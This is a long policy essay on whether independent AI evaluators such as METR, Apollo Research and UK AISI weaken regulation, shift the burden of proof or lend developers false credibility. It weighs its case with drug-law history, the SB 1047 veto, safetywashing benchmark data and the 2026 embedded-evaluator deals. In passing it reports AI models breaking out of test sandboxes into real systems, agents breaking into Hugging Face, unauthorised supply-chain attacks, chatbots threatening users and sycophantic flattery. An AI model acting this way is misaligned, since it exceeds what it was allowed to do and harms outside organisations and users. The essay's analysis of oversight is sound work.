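Ministers, journalists and safety researchers can follow only so many subjects, so evaluation might crowd out regulation in their minds even where no money moves. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, raised a related worry about the safety community. He thought that much work on evaluations followed the pattern "Something must be done. This is something. Therefore this must be done." He judged proposals for new evaluations by four criteria, and he often saw proposals that failed all of them:

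- *Scientific rigour.* A test should be as simple as possible, because every arbitrary choice gives its designers another way to get the result they want. Ngo thought that tests of a model alone could not predict its economic or scientific impact, which depends on how society uses it.
- *Signal across scales.* A test with a single pass mark, such as the Turing test, matters only around the time that models reach it. A better test would track improvement over several orders of magnitude.
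- *Clearly worrying capabilities.* Many people already worry about hacking and deception. Ngo thought that the automation of AI research worried only those who already believed that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.
- *Useful responses.* A test should create a clear point at which people will act. If nobody knows what the action should be, working that out is often more valuable than building the test.

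The last criterion comes closest to Alfour's argument, because the neglected work on responses would include work on regulation. Ngo also expected model releases, demonstrations and early accidents to drive action much better than evaluations would. Events in 2026 partly support this. When Britain announced extra money for UK AISI, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the growing concern to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had put governments under pressure to regulate. It did not cite test scores as a cause. But the incidents happened during testing and training, so they are not entirely separate from evaluation.

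When a reader asked Ngo whether he would have stopped particular grants, he replied that he still favoured funding talented people to work on evaluations, but wanted them to choose better projects.

Later evidence fits his third criterion less well. In November 2026 METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as before (plausible range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Those people probably followed AI closely already, so this is weak evidence about how newcomers would react, but it does suggest that a test of a technical-sounding ability can cause alarm.

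METR's chart of how long a task AI agents can complete has also reached people well outside the field. The Indian Express reported in *How do you measure an AI boom?* that the chart had captured public attention like nothing else in the AI boom, and that Wall Street investors were studying it alongside researchers. Evaluations can therefore increase total public attention to AI rather than just take it from campaigners. But attention to AI progress does not automatically become support for regulation, because an investor may see the chart as a reason to buy shares.

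Evaluators inside government now have unusually good access to decision-makers. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that UK AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and the institute's chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Evaluators could use that access to press for rules or to recommend more testing. Whether evaluation draws money, people and attention away from regulation depends more on that choice than on the size of their budget.

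### Whether evaluators avoid speaking of extinction

Alfour also accuses evaluators of keeping quiet about extinction, which he considers the most important danger. He used Google to search three organisations' websites for "extinction" and reported no results for UK AISI, two for METR and one for Apollo. In his view, this silence makes evaluation attractive to employees and funders who worry about extinction but do not want to say so in public.

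The counts are reasonable evidence that these organisations rarely use the word on their websites, but poor evidence that they ignore the subject, because the searches would miss any page that described the same danger in other terms. In November 2026, METR's website carried a warning that "humanity could lose control of AI systems that are broadly more capable than us" and that pursue goals in conflict with human interests. Apollo Research has published a "Loss of Control Playbook". Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, warned that misaligned systems could act in ways beyond human control, "with profound global implications", as Transformer reported.

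Alfour can reasonably answer that these phrases are softer. A minister who reads about "loss of control" may picture a computer failure, but is unlikely to misunderstand "extinction". If evaluators chose the softer words to keep their access to companies and officials, they may have given the public a weaker warning than they privately thought justified. But they may also have chosen them because their tests measure abilities such as hacking and self-replication, and no test result shows how likely extinction is. The search counts don't show why they chose these words.

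They also don't show that anyone heard less about extinction as a result. People who want to avoid the subject in public might not have campaigned on it even if evaluation jobs had not existed. One could test the claim by comparing lawmakers briefed by an evaluator with lawmakers briefed by a campaigner, to see what each group understands afterwards and which does more to support a law.

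## Whether evaluation moves the burden of proof from developers to the public

Alfour's second claim is that outside testing reverses the burden of proof. This could be true even if evaluation had taken no money from regulation. The burden of proof matters because it determines who must make the case, and therefore what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as evidence about AI often is.

### From expert disagreement to a duty to show safety

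Alfour reasons as follows:

- Leading AI experts warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction.
- Experts disagree wildly about how likely that is, when the first general AI systems will arrive and how to make them safe.
- When experts cannot agree on the facts and still warn of extinction, caution should win. Developers should have to show that their research will not kill everyone, and stop if they can't.
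- Outside evaluators do the opposite. They let development continue until someone else shows that a particular system is dangerous.

The April 2023 post *Shifting the burden of proof* criticized only "some people" who work on evaluations for apparently assuming that a model is safe if their tests find no evidence of danger.

Alfour's best evidence comes from the evaluators. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, wrote that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It added that it was not a regulator and not responsible for developers' release decisions. AISI has also described the science as too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Alfour concludes that if outside testers cannot establish safety, the developers should have to. The institute's refusal to call any system safe also counts in its favour, because it does not invite people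 to treat the institute's silence as approval, but developers can still release their systems without that designation.

The third premise is the weakest as Alfour states it. He asks for proof "beyond a shadow of doubt", a stricter standard than criminal courts use and one that probably no new technology could meet. A milder standard would still put the burden on developers.

Disagreement among experts also doesn't favour caution by itself. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from general AI, because there are no past data to calibrate a prediction, and that policymakers should therefore not act on speculative estimates. Alfour starts from much the same ignorance and draws the opposite conclusion. Choosing between them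 requires comparing the harm from releasing a dangerous system with the benefits lost by holding back a safe one.

### What happens to an inconclusive result

Suppose developers build 100 AI systems, 5 of them dangerous. A test never gives a wrong answer, but it is inconclusive for 40% of the dangerous systems and 40% of the safe ones. It therefore identifies 3 dangerous systems and clears 57 safe ones. That leaves 2 dangerous and 38 safe systems that nobody can tell apart.

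If developers may release a system unless someone shows that it is dangerous, they release all 40 of these, including the 2 dangerous ones. If someone must first show that a system is safe, developers can release none of them on the same test results, which holds back the 2 dangerous systems but also the 38 safe ones.

| Default | Testing | Dangerous systems released | Safe systems held back |
|---|---|---|---|
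| Release | None | 5 | 0 |
| Release | The test above | 2 | 0 |
| Prohibition | None | 0 | 95 |
| Prohibition | The test above | 0 | 38 |

Testing benefits the public when release is the default, by keeping 3 dangerous systems off the market, and benefits developers when prohibition is the default, by letting them sell 57 safe ones. A developer that may release a system after an inconclusive result also has little reason to pay for a clearer one, while a developer that needs clearance has a strong reason to.

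Prohibition holds back 19 safe systems for every dangerous one it stops, so it is the better default if releasing a dangerous system does more than 19 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. Better testing would not change this ratio. If the test were inconclusive for only 10% of safe systems and 10% of dangerous ones, prohibition would hold back 9.5 safe systems on average to stop 0.5 dangerous ones, still 19 to 1, although the choice of default would matter less.

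Experts disagree about what share of AI systems is dangerous, and that share determines how many safe systems prohibition would hold back for each dangerous one it stopped. If 1 system in 1,000 were dangerous, the ratio would be 999 to 1. Preventing extinction would justify that, but preventing a chatbot from giving poor financial advice probably would not.

The example overstates what today's tests can do, because a clean result rarely proves that a model is safe. Suppose the test still identified 3 of the 5 dangerous systems but could never show that a safe one was safe. Prohibition would then hold back all 95 safe systems, the same number as with no testing. Putting the burden on developers today could therefore come close to banning new frontier models. Alfour would probably accept that, since he wants a ban on superintelligence, but people who support shifting the burden because it sounds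 like ordinary product safety might not.

### Whether evaluation created the permissive default

Evaluators did not move the burden of proof from developers, because developers did not carry it before. When ARC tested GPT-4, neither the United States nor Britain had a general law that required developers to show that a language model was safe before releasing it. A reader who replied to *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* explained that this is normal in common-law countries, where an activity is unregulated until the public persuades legislators to regulate it.

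This reply refutes the claim that evaluators created the default, but it addresses only the burden of getting a law passed, which campaigners always carry. The law itself can still require developers to show that their systems are safe, and nothing in the common-law tradition prevents this. Alfour could therefore say that evaluators should have campaigned for such a law, but they instead designed their work around not having one.

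He could also make the weaker claim that evaluation prolongs the permissive default. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* called a better understanding of AI's capabilities and risks "the first step" and said this understanding would then inform regulation. Officials who follow this order can keep studying AI for years without deciding against regulation. But Britain might not have regulated sooner without the institute, because a government that wants to wait can do so without testing anything.

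Testing does not have to come with a permissive default either. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that UK AISI's approach was failing to give appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. It recommended replacing the voluntary arrangement with new statutory powers and testing systems with closer attention to how people would use them. A company can also choose a more cautious default. When OpenAI slowed Astra, it treated an inconclusive result as a reason to hold back, at least for a few weeks.

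### Drug law before and after 1962

The reader who defended evaluators compared AI with medicines. American drug law is a useful comparison because companies tested drugs under both defaults.

Before 1938, a company could sell a drug without testing it. In 1937 one company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a drug against infections, after testing little more than its taste and colour. The liquid contained a chemical relative of antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. The reader mistakenly dated this duty to 1962.

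Under the 1938 act, a drug application still took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. In 1962 Congress replaced this with a requirement that the agency explicitly decide on each application, normally within 180 days. It also required substantial evidence that a drug worked.

Thalidomide, a sedative that some doctors also gave for morning sickness, showed how much the old rule depended on individual officials. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell it in the United States, where it would have gone on sale automatically if nobody at the FDA had acted within 60 days. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann recounted that she found the company's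 evidence closer to testimonials than to clinical research. She returned the application as incomplete before the deadline and kept asking for more data, even after the company complained to her superior. Doctors in Germany and Australia did not link the drug to severe birth defects until late 1961. It caused 8,000 to 10,000 such defects worldwide.

Some Americans took thalidomide anyway, because the company had given the drug to as many as 20,000 patients in what it called an investigation. About 10 of the 17 known American cases of thalidomide birth defects came from that investigation. A rule about release offers little protection from harm that happens earlier, which matters for Alfour's argument because he stresses that many forecasts place the greatest danger from AI in development.

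The 1962 change made weak evidence of effectiveness count against a drug, as the case of another company, Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, shows. Before the change, the FDA told Hynson that its studies were not controlled well enough to support its claims that a drug worked. It still let the application take effect, because the 1938 act allowed it to judge a drug on safety alone, according to FindLaw's text of the case. After 1962, Hynson submitted evidence of effectiveness, an expert panel found it insufficient, and the FDA gave notice that it intended to withdraw approval. The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973).

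The FDA concluded that about a third of the new drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 did not work. It also credits the 1962 law with leading many companies to set up rigorous research programmes, including controlled trials, for the first time. The agency has an interest in praising its own powers, but the claim is plausible because companies have more reason to test carefully when an inconclusive result keeps their product off the market. For two decades, people also argued over whether the law made Americans wait longer for medicines than patients in other countries.

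The history partly supports both sides. Drug bills stalled in Congress until the deaths of 1937, and the 1962 bill lacked support until its sponsor, Senator Estes Kefauver, leaked the story of Kelsey and thalidomide to *The Washington Post*. As the reader said, the public had to persuade legislators first, and that took two disasters. But Kelsey's scrutiny under the permissive default helped the campaign that ended it, so testing did not entrench the old rule in that case. Kelsey, however, had the legal power to refuse approval, which METR and Apollo Research do not. Drug regulators also had clinical trials, which can show that a drug is safe enough to approve, and AI has no comparable test yet.

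### When legislators ask for more evidence

Legislators who want proof of danger before they act can end up waiting for evidence that only a law would produce. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell make this objection to calls for "evidence-based AI policy". They argue against holding every rule to the same high standard of evidence, because some rules exist to gather it.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation. Requiring food companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation, as is requiring AI developers to report risks. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to introduce process regulation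 sooner.

Casper and colleagues argue, in part, that developers control much of the evidence and may prefer not to share it. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Companies therefore have a reason not to create records that nobody requires. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues think those successes contributed to engineers neglecting warnings.

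Casper and colleagues also compare today's demands for evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay regulation. A 2024 article argued for strong evidence before any "highly committal" AI policy, and five of its seventeen authors had company ties that it did not disclose. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but honest scientists ask for more evidence too, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who does so as one camp. Their argument about incentives is stronger, because it holds even if everyone is sincere.

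*Pitfalls* supports Alfour's worry that the search for evidence can become a reason to wait, but it gives less support to his conclusion about evaluators. Casper and colleagues' 15 goals for process regulation include government AI institutes and compulsory risk assessments by independent third parties, so they want more outside testing, required by law. They also say that uncertainty can sometimes justify postponing substantive regulation, which would include the ban Alfour wants.

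Their survey of seven jurisdictions in February 2025 fits his worry better. Britain and the United States each had an AI institute but none of the other 14 measures in force, while the European Union had nine of the 15 in full. Governments with a testing institute may feel less need for rules, but a simpler explanation is that a government can set up an institute without passing a law.

Critics often object that such rules would burden developers too much. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do even the most demanding things on the list. Rules would still add something, because companies can abandon their promises under competitive pressure, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge to pause.

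### The veto of SB 1047

Casper and colleagues cite the veto of California's SB 1047 as one of the calls for evidence that worry them. Much of what the bill required was process regulation. Developers of large AI models, and companies that supplied the computing power, would have had to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Technology companies would have had to be able to turn off models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, said the bill's main effect was to make anyone who spent $100 million on a model write, publish and follow a safety protocol.

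In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, California's governor, Newsom (2024), objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

His other main reason was a lack of evidence. He would not "settle for a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted, but it "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He gave the example of the US AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks. He also announced that the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others would help the state produce its own analysis of frontier models' capabilities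 and risks (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024).

This wording is some of the best evidence for the weaker form of Alfour's claim. Newsom described the central question as whether to regulate models by their cost and computing power, or whether "we should evaluate the system's actual risks". He presented evaluation as an alternative to the bill's threshold, and he named a government evaluator while vetoing the bill.

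However, Newsom cited no test result, and his objection to the size threshold did not depend on tests. Silicon Valley would also have opposed the bill without them. So evaluation probably did not cause the veto, though it may have made waiting easier to defend. Newsom did agree that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and the state has since passed a narrower law, SB 53.

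The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. In a statement published by the California State Senate, he said that leading AI experts had helped to write it and that nobody could enforce the industry's voluntary commitments. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds of this kind on practical grounds, arguing that cost and computing power may be the only workable guide to which systems need attention until government agencies can evaluate AI systems well. When a process rule covers a safe system by mistake, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork but can still release the system. The 19-to-1 ratio in the worked example therefore does not apply to such rules.

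### Making developers defend their tests

Barnett and Thiergart proposed a way to keep evaluations while putting the burden on developers. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they argued that any regulation based on evaluations should make developers state the assumptions behind their tests and defend them. Three of these assumptions concern tests of existing models:

- *Threat modelling:* the developer has considered all the important ways in which the model could cause serious harm.
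- *Proxy tasks:* a model that fails the test task would also fail at the dangerous task it stands for.
- *Elicitation:* the testers have brought out the model's abilities well enough to rely on the score.

They would have regulators halt development if a test showed unacceptable danger or if a developer could not adequately justify its assumptions, so an inconclusive test would hold a system back. For example, a developer could not have justified relying on GPT-4 Turbo's low first score for exploiting buffer overflows, because better tools raised the score so much.

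Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. A strict regulator might therefore halt frontier development immediately, much as Alfour would like. A lenient one could accept weak justifications, which would bring back the permissive default with more paperwork. The amount of proof required would therefore matter as much as who has to supply it. The regulator would also need staff who could tell a sound justification from a weak one, and many of the people best able to do that now work for evaluators such as METR and UK AISI.

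## Whether evaluation gives false assurance and lends developers credibility

Alfour's third claim is that outside evaluators give developers unearned credibility. METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI all stress their independence, and in his experience people take these organizations' silence about extinction as neutral confirmation that the situation isn't urgent.

The claim mixes two problems. People can misread an accurate result from an independent tester, and they can put too much trust in a result from a tester who depends on the developer.

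### How much a clean result should reassure

A clean result usually justifies some confidence. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, and that a test finds it in 60% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. The test catches 30 dangerous models and gives the other 970 a clean result, including 20 that are dangerous. A clean result should therefore lower a reader's estimate of the risk from 5% to about 2%, and a reader who lowers it to zero has false assurance.

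Now suppose the test catches only 20% of the dangerous models because elicitation is weak. It gives 990 models a clean result, and 40 of those are dangerous, so the estimate should fall only to about 4%. In both cases, the tester would announce that it found no dangerous capability. Readers would need the detection rate to know how reassured to be, but testers can't supply it with any confidence because they would have to know which abilities they had missed.

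### From a test report to a postponed decision

A clean result does harm through false assurance only if several things happen in turn. A tester reports that a model failed certain tasks, and a developer or journalist restates this as a judgement that the model is safe. The audience then worries less, and somebody who could have acted delays acting.

There is some evidence that developers restate results too broadly. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ's Disambiguated part contains questions whose answers are in the text. BBQ's creators presented this part as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that reveal bias, but Google DeepMind reported higher scores on it as a measure of safety.

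A more recent case concerns an explanation of accidents rather than a test score. In 2026 Claude models got out of cybersecurity test environments and into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. That account comes from a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduced. (Zvi Mowshowitz blogs as thezvi.)

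Outside evaluators can also correct a developer's reassurance. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research. METR published two versions of its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the second version anticipated. But such a review can be easy to misquote. Mowshowitz headed one item "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", and a company that wanted to sound reassuring could quote only the second half.

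The evidence that evaluations make audiences less concerned is much weaker. Alfour relies on personal experience, and neither he nor the readers who replied to him cited a survey or an experiment. The best-known results of 2026 had the opposite effect. For example, METR's study of how AI was speeding up research at Anthropic raised concern about AI systems that build their successors. But alarming results get more coverage, so a loss of concern after many clean results would be hard to notice.

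Researchers could measure this fairly cheaply with an experiment. They could show one group of legislative staff a clean result with the tester's caveats, show a second group the developer's summary of it, and show a third group nothing. They would then ask all three groups how worried they were and whether they supported a pending bill. If only the developer's summary lowered concern, the remedy would be to control how companies describe results, and there would be little reason to stop testing.

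There is also no evidence that a clean evaluation result led anyone to postpone action. Newsom's veto message comes closest, but he named a government evaluator without citing any result.

### Safety benchmarks that mostly measured ability

Safetywashing means presenting ordinary capability gains or weak measures as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues wanted to know how many safety benchmarks, meaning standard tests that researchers use to compare models, left room for it. They studied 27 base models and 26 chat models of the Llama 3 generation, and proceeded in three steps:

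- They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the scores on a common scale.
- They used principal component analysis, which finds the single weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. In symbols, model *i*'s capability score is (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ, where *B* is the table of scores and *PC*₁ holds the weights. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among chat models.
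- They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed (Spearman's correlation). Perfect agreement gives 100%, and a negative figure means that more capable models did worse on safety.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues counted anything under 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

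| Benchmark | What it was supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress in supervising stronger AI systems | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
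| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A company could therefore have improved its scores on the first four benchmarks just by training a bigger model, and called this progress on safety. That would be misleading, since the Sycophancy result shows that the more capable models flattered users more.

The choice of metric could also matter. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and calibration when they measured calibration by the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, but only a 20.1% correlation when they used a purer measure of calibration error. The Brier score can be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, but it is misleading for comparing different models.

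The study shows that companies could safetywash, but gives little evidence about how often they did or whether anyone believed them. It also applies poorly to the dangerous-capability tests that METR and UK AISI run. A higher score on a hacking test suggests a more dangerous model, so a company can't easily advertise it as a safety improvement.

### Whether evaluators should hold back reassuring results

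One reader of *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* thought that Alfour had overstated his case but offered another argument against evaluations. The reader expected powerful people to wish one day that they had made AI their top priority years earlier, and to regret any conversation with an evaluator that had left them calmer. Evaluators, in the reader's view, tend to think that nobody should regret listening to them because they only explain facts. The reader doubted that telling newcomers that a certain model "can't cause catastrophe Z yet" helps them, and suggested that sharing mainly the alarming facts might be more cooperative, but admitted that such reasoning was not a solid basis for decisions.

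The argument assumes that AI will be as dangerous as the reader expects. Someone who doubts this has no reason to expect the regret, and would reasonably feel manipulated if they learned that an evaluator had chosen the facts to frighten them.

Withholding good results also works badly as a tactic. Suppose the tester in the 1,000-model example publishes only bad results. Anyone who knows this policy, and knows the tester has examined a model, can infer a clean result from the tester's silence and will lower their estimate to 2% anyway. Only people who don't know the policy will stay at 5%, and they may stop trusting the tester when they find out.

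Readers also need reassuring figures to interpret alarming ones. UK AISI's figure for GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised supply-chain attacks was striking partly because the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol had been so much lower. If the institute had suppressed low figures, readers could not have seen the increase and might have suspected it of choosing the test with the worst result.

Still, newcomers may read that AI can't do something and overlook that this may change. An evaluator who finds no dangerous capability can reduce that risk by publishing the result together with the trend in capabilities, the test's known weaknesses and a date after which nobody should rely on the result.

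### What METR said about its own early work

People overestimated METR's role in its first years. Beth Barnes, its chief executive, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that she wouldn't describe anything METR had done so far as "actually providing meaningful oversight". METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had no formal permission to alert anyone if it found something worrying.

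METR later published a clarification asking people not to regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, because there was confusion about whether it was an auditor. It had done informal pilots and research collaborations, and it lacked the access for a proper evaluation. It had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release. In the discussion that followed, someone writing for METR explained that the organisation wanted to avoid accidental safetywashing. Some people apparently believed that METR had official oversight relationships with all the leading companies and would speak up about anything really concerning.

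This is the best evidence for Alfour's claim about credibility, because METR had no reason to invent the misunderstanding. It doesn't show how many people shared the misunderstanding or whether any of them acted differently because of it. METR's correction also counts against the idea that evaluators encourage false assurance.

Someone writing for Anthropic cited the correction as evidence that no third party could yet perform an audit, and called third-party auditing a "fabricated option" for now. A critic replied that Anthropic could give METR earlier and better access and let it publish. The METR commenter also thought METR was limited more by companies' willingness to share access and information than by its own capacity or expertise.

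### Dependence on developers

Alfour writes that AI companies decide whether and when evaluators get access to a model, and what they must keep confidential. He says evaluators present the companies as partners and do the testing for free. Insiders told him they can't criticise the companies publicly without losing access, but he doesn't name the insiders or their employers, so nobody else can verify this.

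A public statement supports a milder version. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, they said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting their report. They had also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. But they stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

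The same investigation shows how much outside investigators can depend on the developer for what they see. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, as saying that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

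Alfour also objects to staff moving between companies and evaluators. Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before METR. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. A head of safety at the US institute had worked at OpenAI and had once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive, though a reader pointed out that this was nine years earlier. Alfour worries less about any one person than about the effect of shared careers and friendships. A tester who might want a job at a company, or has friends there, has a reason to go easy on it, and people from the same background may overlook the same dangers.

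METR has disclosed some of these ties, saying that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges (2026) quoted the disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and thought it understated the problem, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

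Readers who defended the evaluators replied that few people understand these systems well enough to test them, and that most of them have worked at an AI company or know someone who works at one. Financial regulators such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission also recruit from Wall Street. One reader wanted critics to point to bad decisions by evaluators instead of inferring bad behaviour from their friendships and former employers. Alfour answered that associations are also evidence, and are harder to fake than public conduct, since people lie and withhold information.

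Evaluators' conduct is better evidence than their associations when outsiders can see it. Outsiders mostly couldn't while METR worked under strict non-disclosure agreements, so it was reasonable for them to give some weight to associations. Evaluators have since published findings that embarrassed the developers they evaluated, which no one would have expected from their associations alone. The comparison with finance helps the evaluators less, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. As Gyges pointed out, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, so former colleagues and shared offices may matter more at METR than at an agency with legal powers.

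### The pledge to embed evaluators

Access had improved by early 2026. The four developers in the Frontier Risk Report let METR see their internal models' raw reasoning, and METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei went further and proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would match it.

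Evaluators quickly published their own terms. More than 100 people, including staff of METR and the leaders of the testing non-profit Transluce, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, protection from retaliation and the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors. They also wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. Under these terms, the company could redact secrets only through a time-limited process.

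Four days later, OpenAI released its own list of principles, which included allowing time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal for software flaws that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a company broke its own safety rules.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval rights over the full text of reports. A contract seen by Reuters barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

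### What Anthropic and OpenAI have delivered

Anthropic has come closest to the pledge. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Its other evaluators had much less access then, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The company has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish.

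Its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, fits the Forum's conditions poorly. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted. METR has no comparable commercial tie to Anthropic, so "independent" means something different for each evaluator.

In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, evaluators may learn less if employees think talking to them is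 risky.

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms of four arrangements at the two companies show how much they vary:

| Evaluator and host | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
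| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and training records; unapproved employees only with OpenAI's involvement | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

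The restriction on internal-only models matters because companies use their most capable systems internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will report which access requests OpenAI declined, and will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

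Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) allow Apollo to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

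METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported that OpenAI acknowledged this scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems in training. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked much like contract work.

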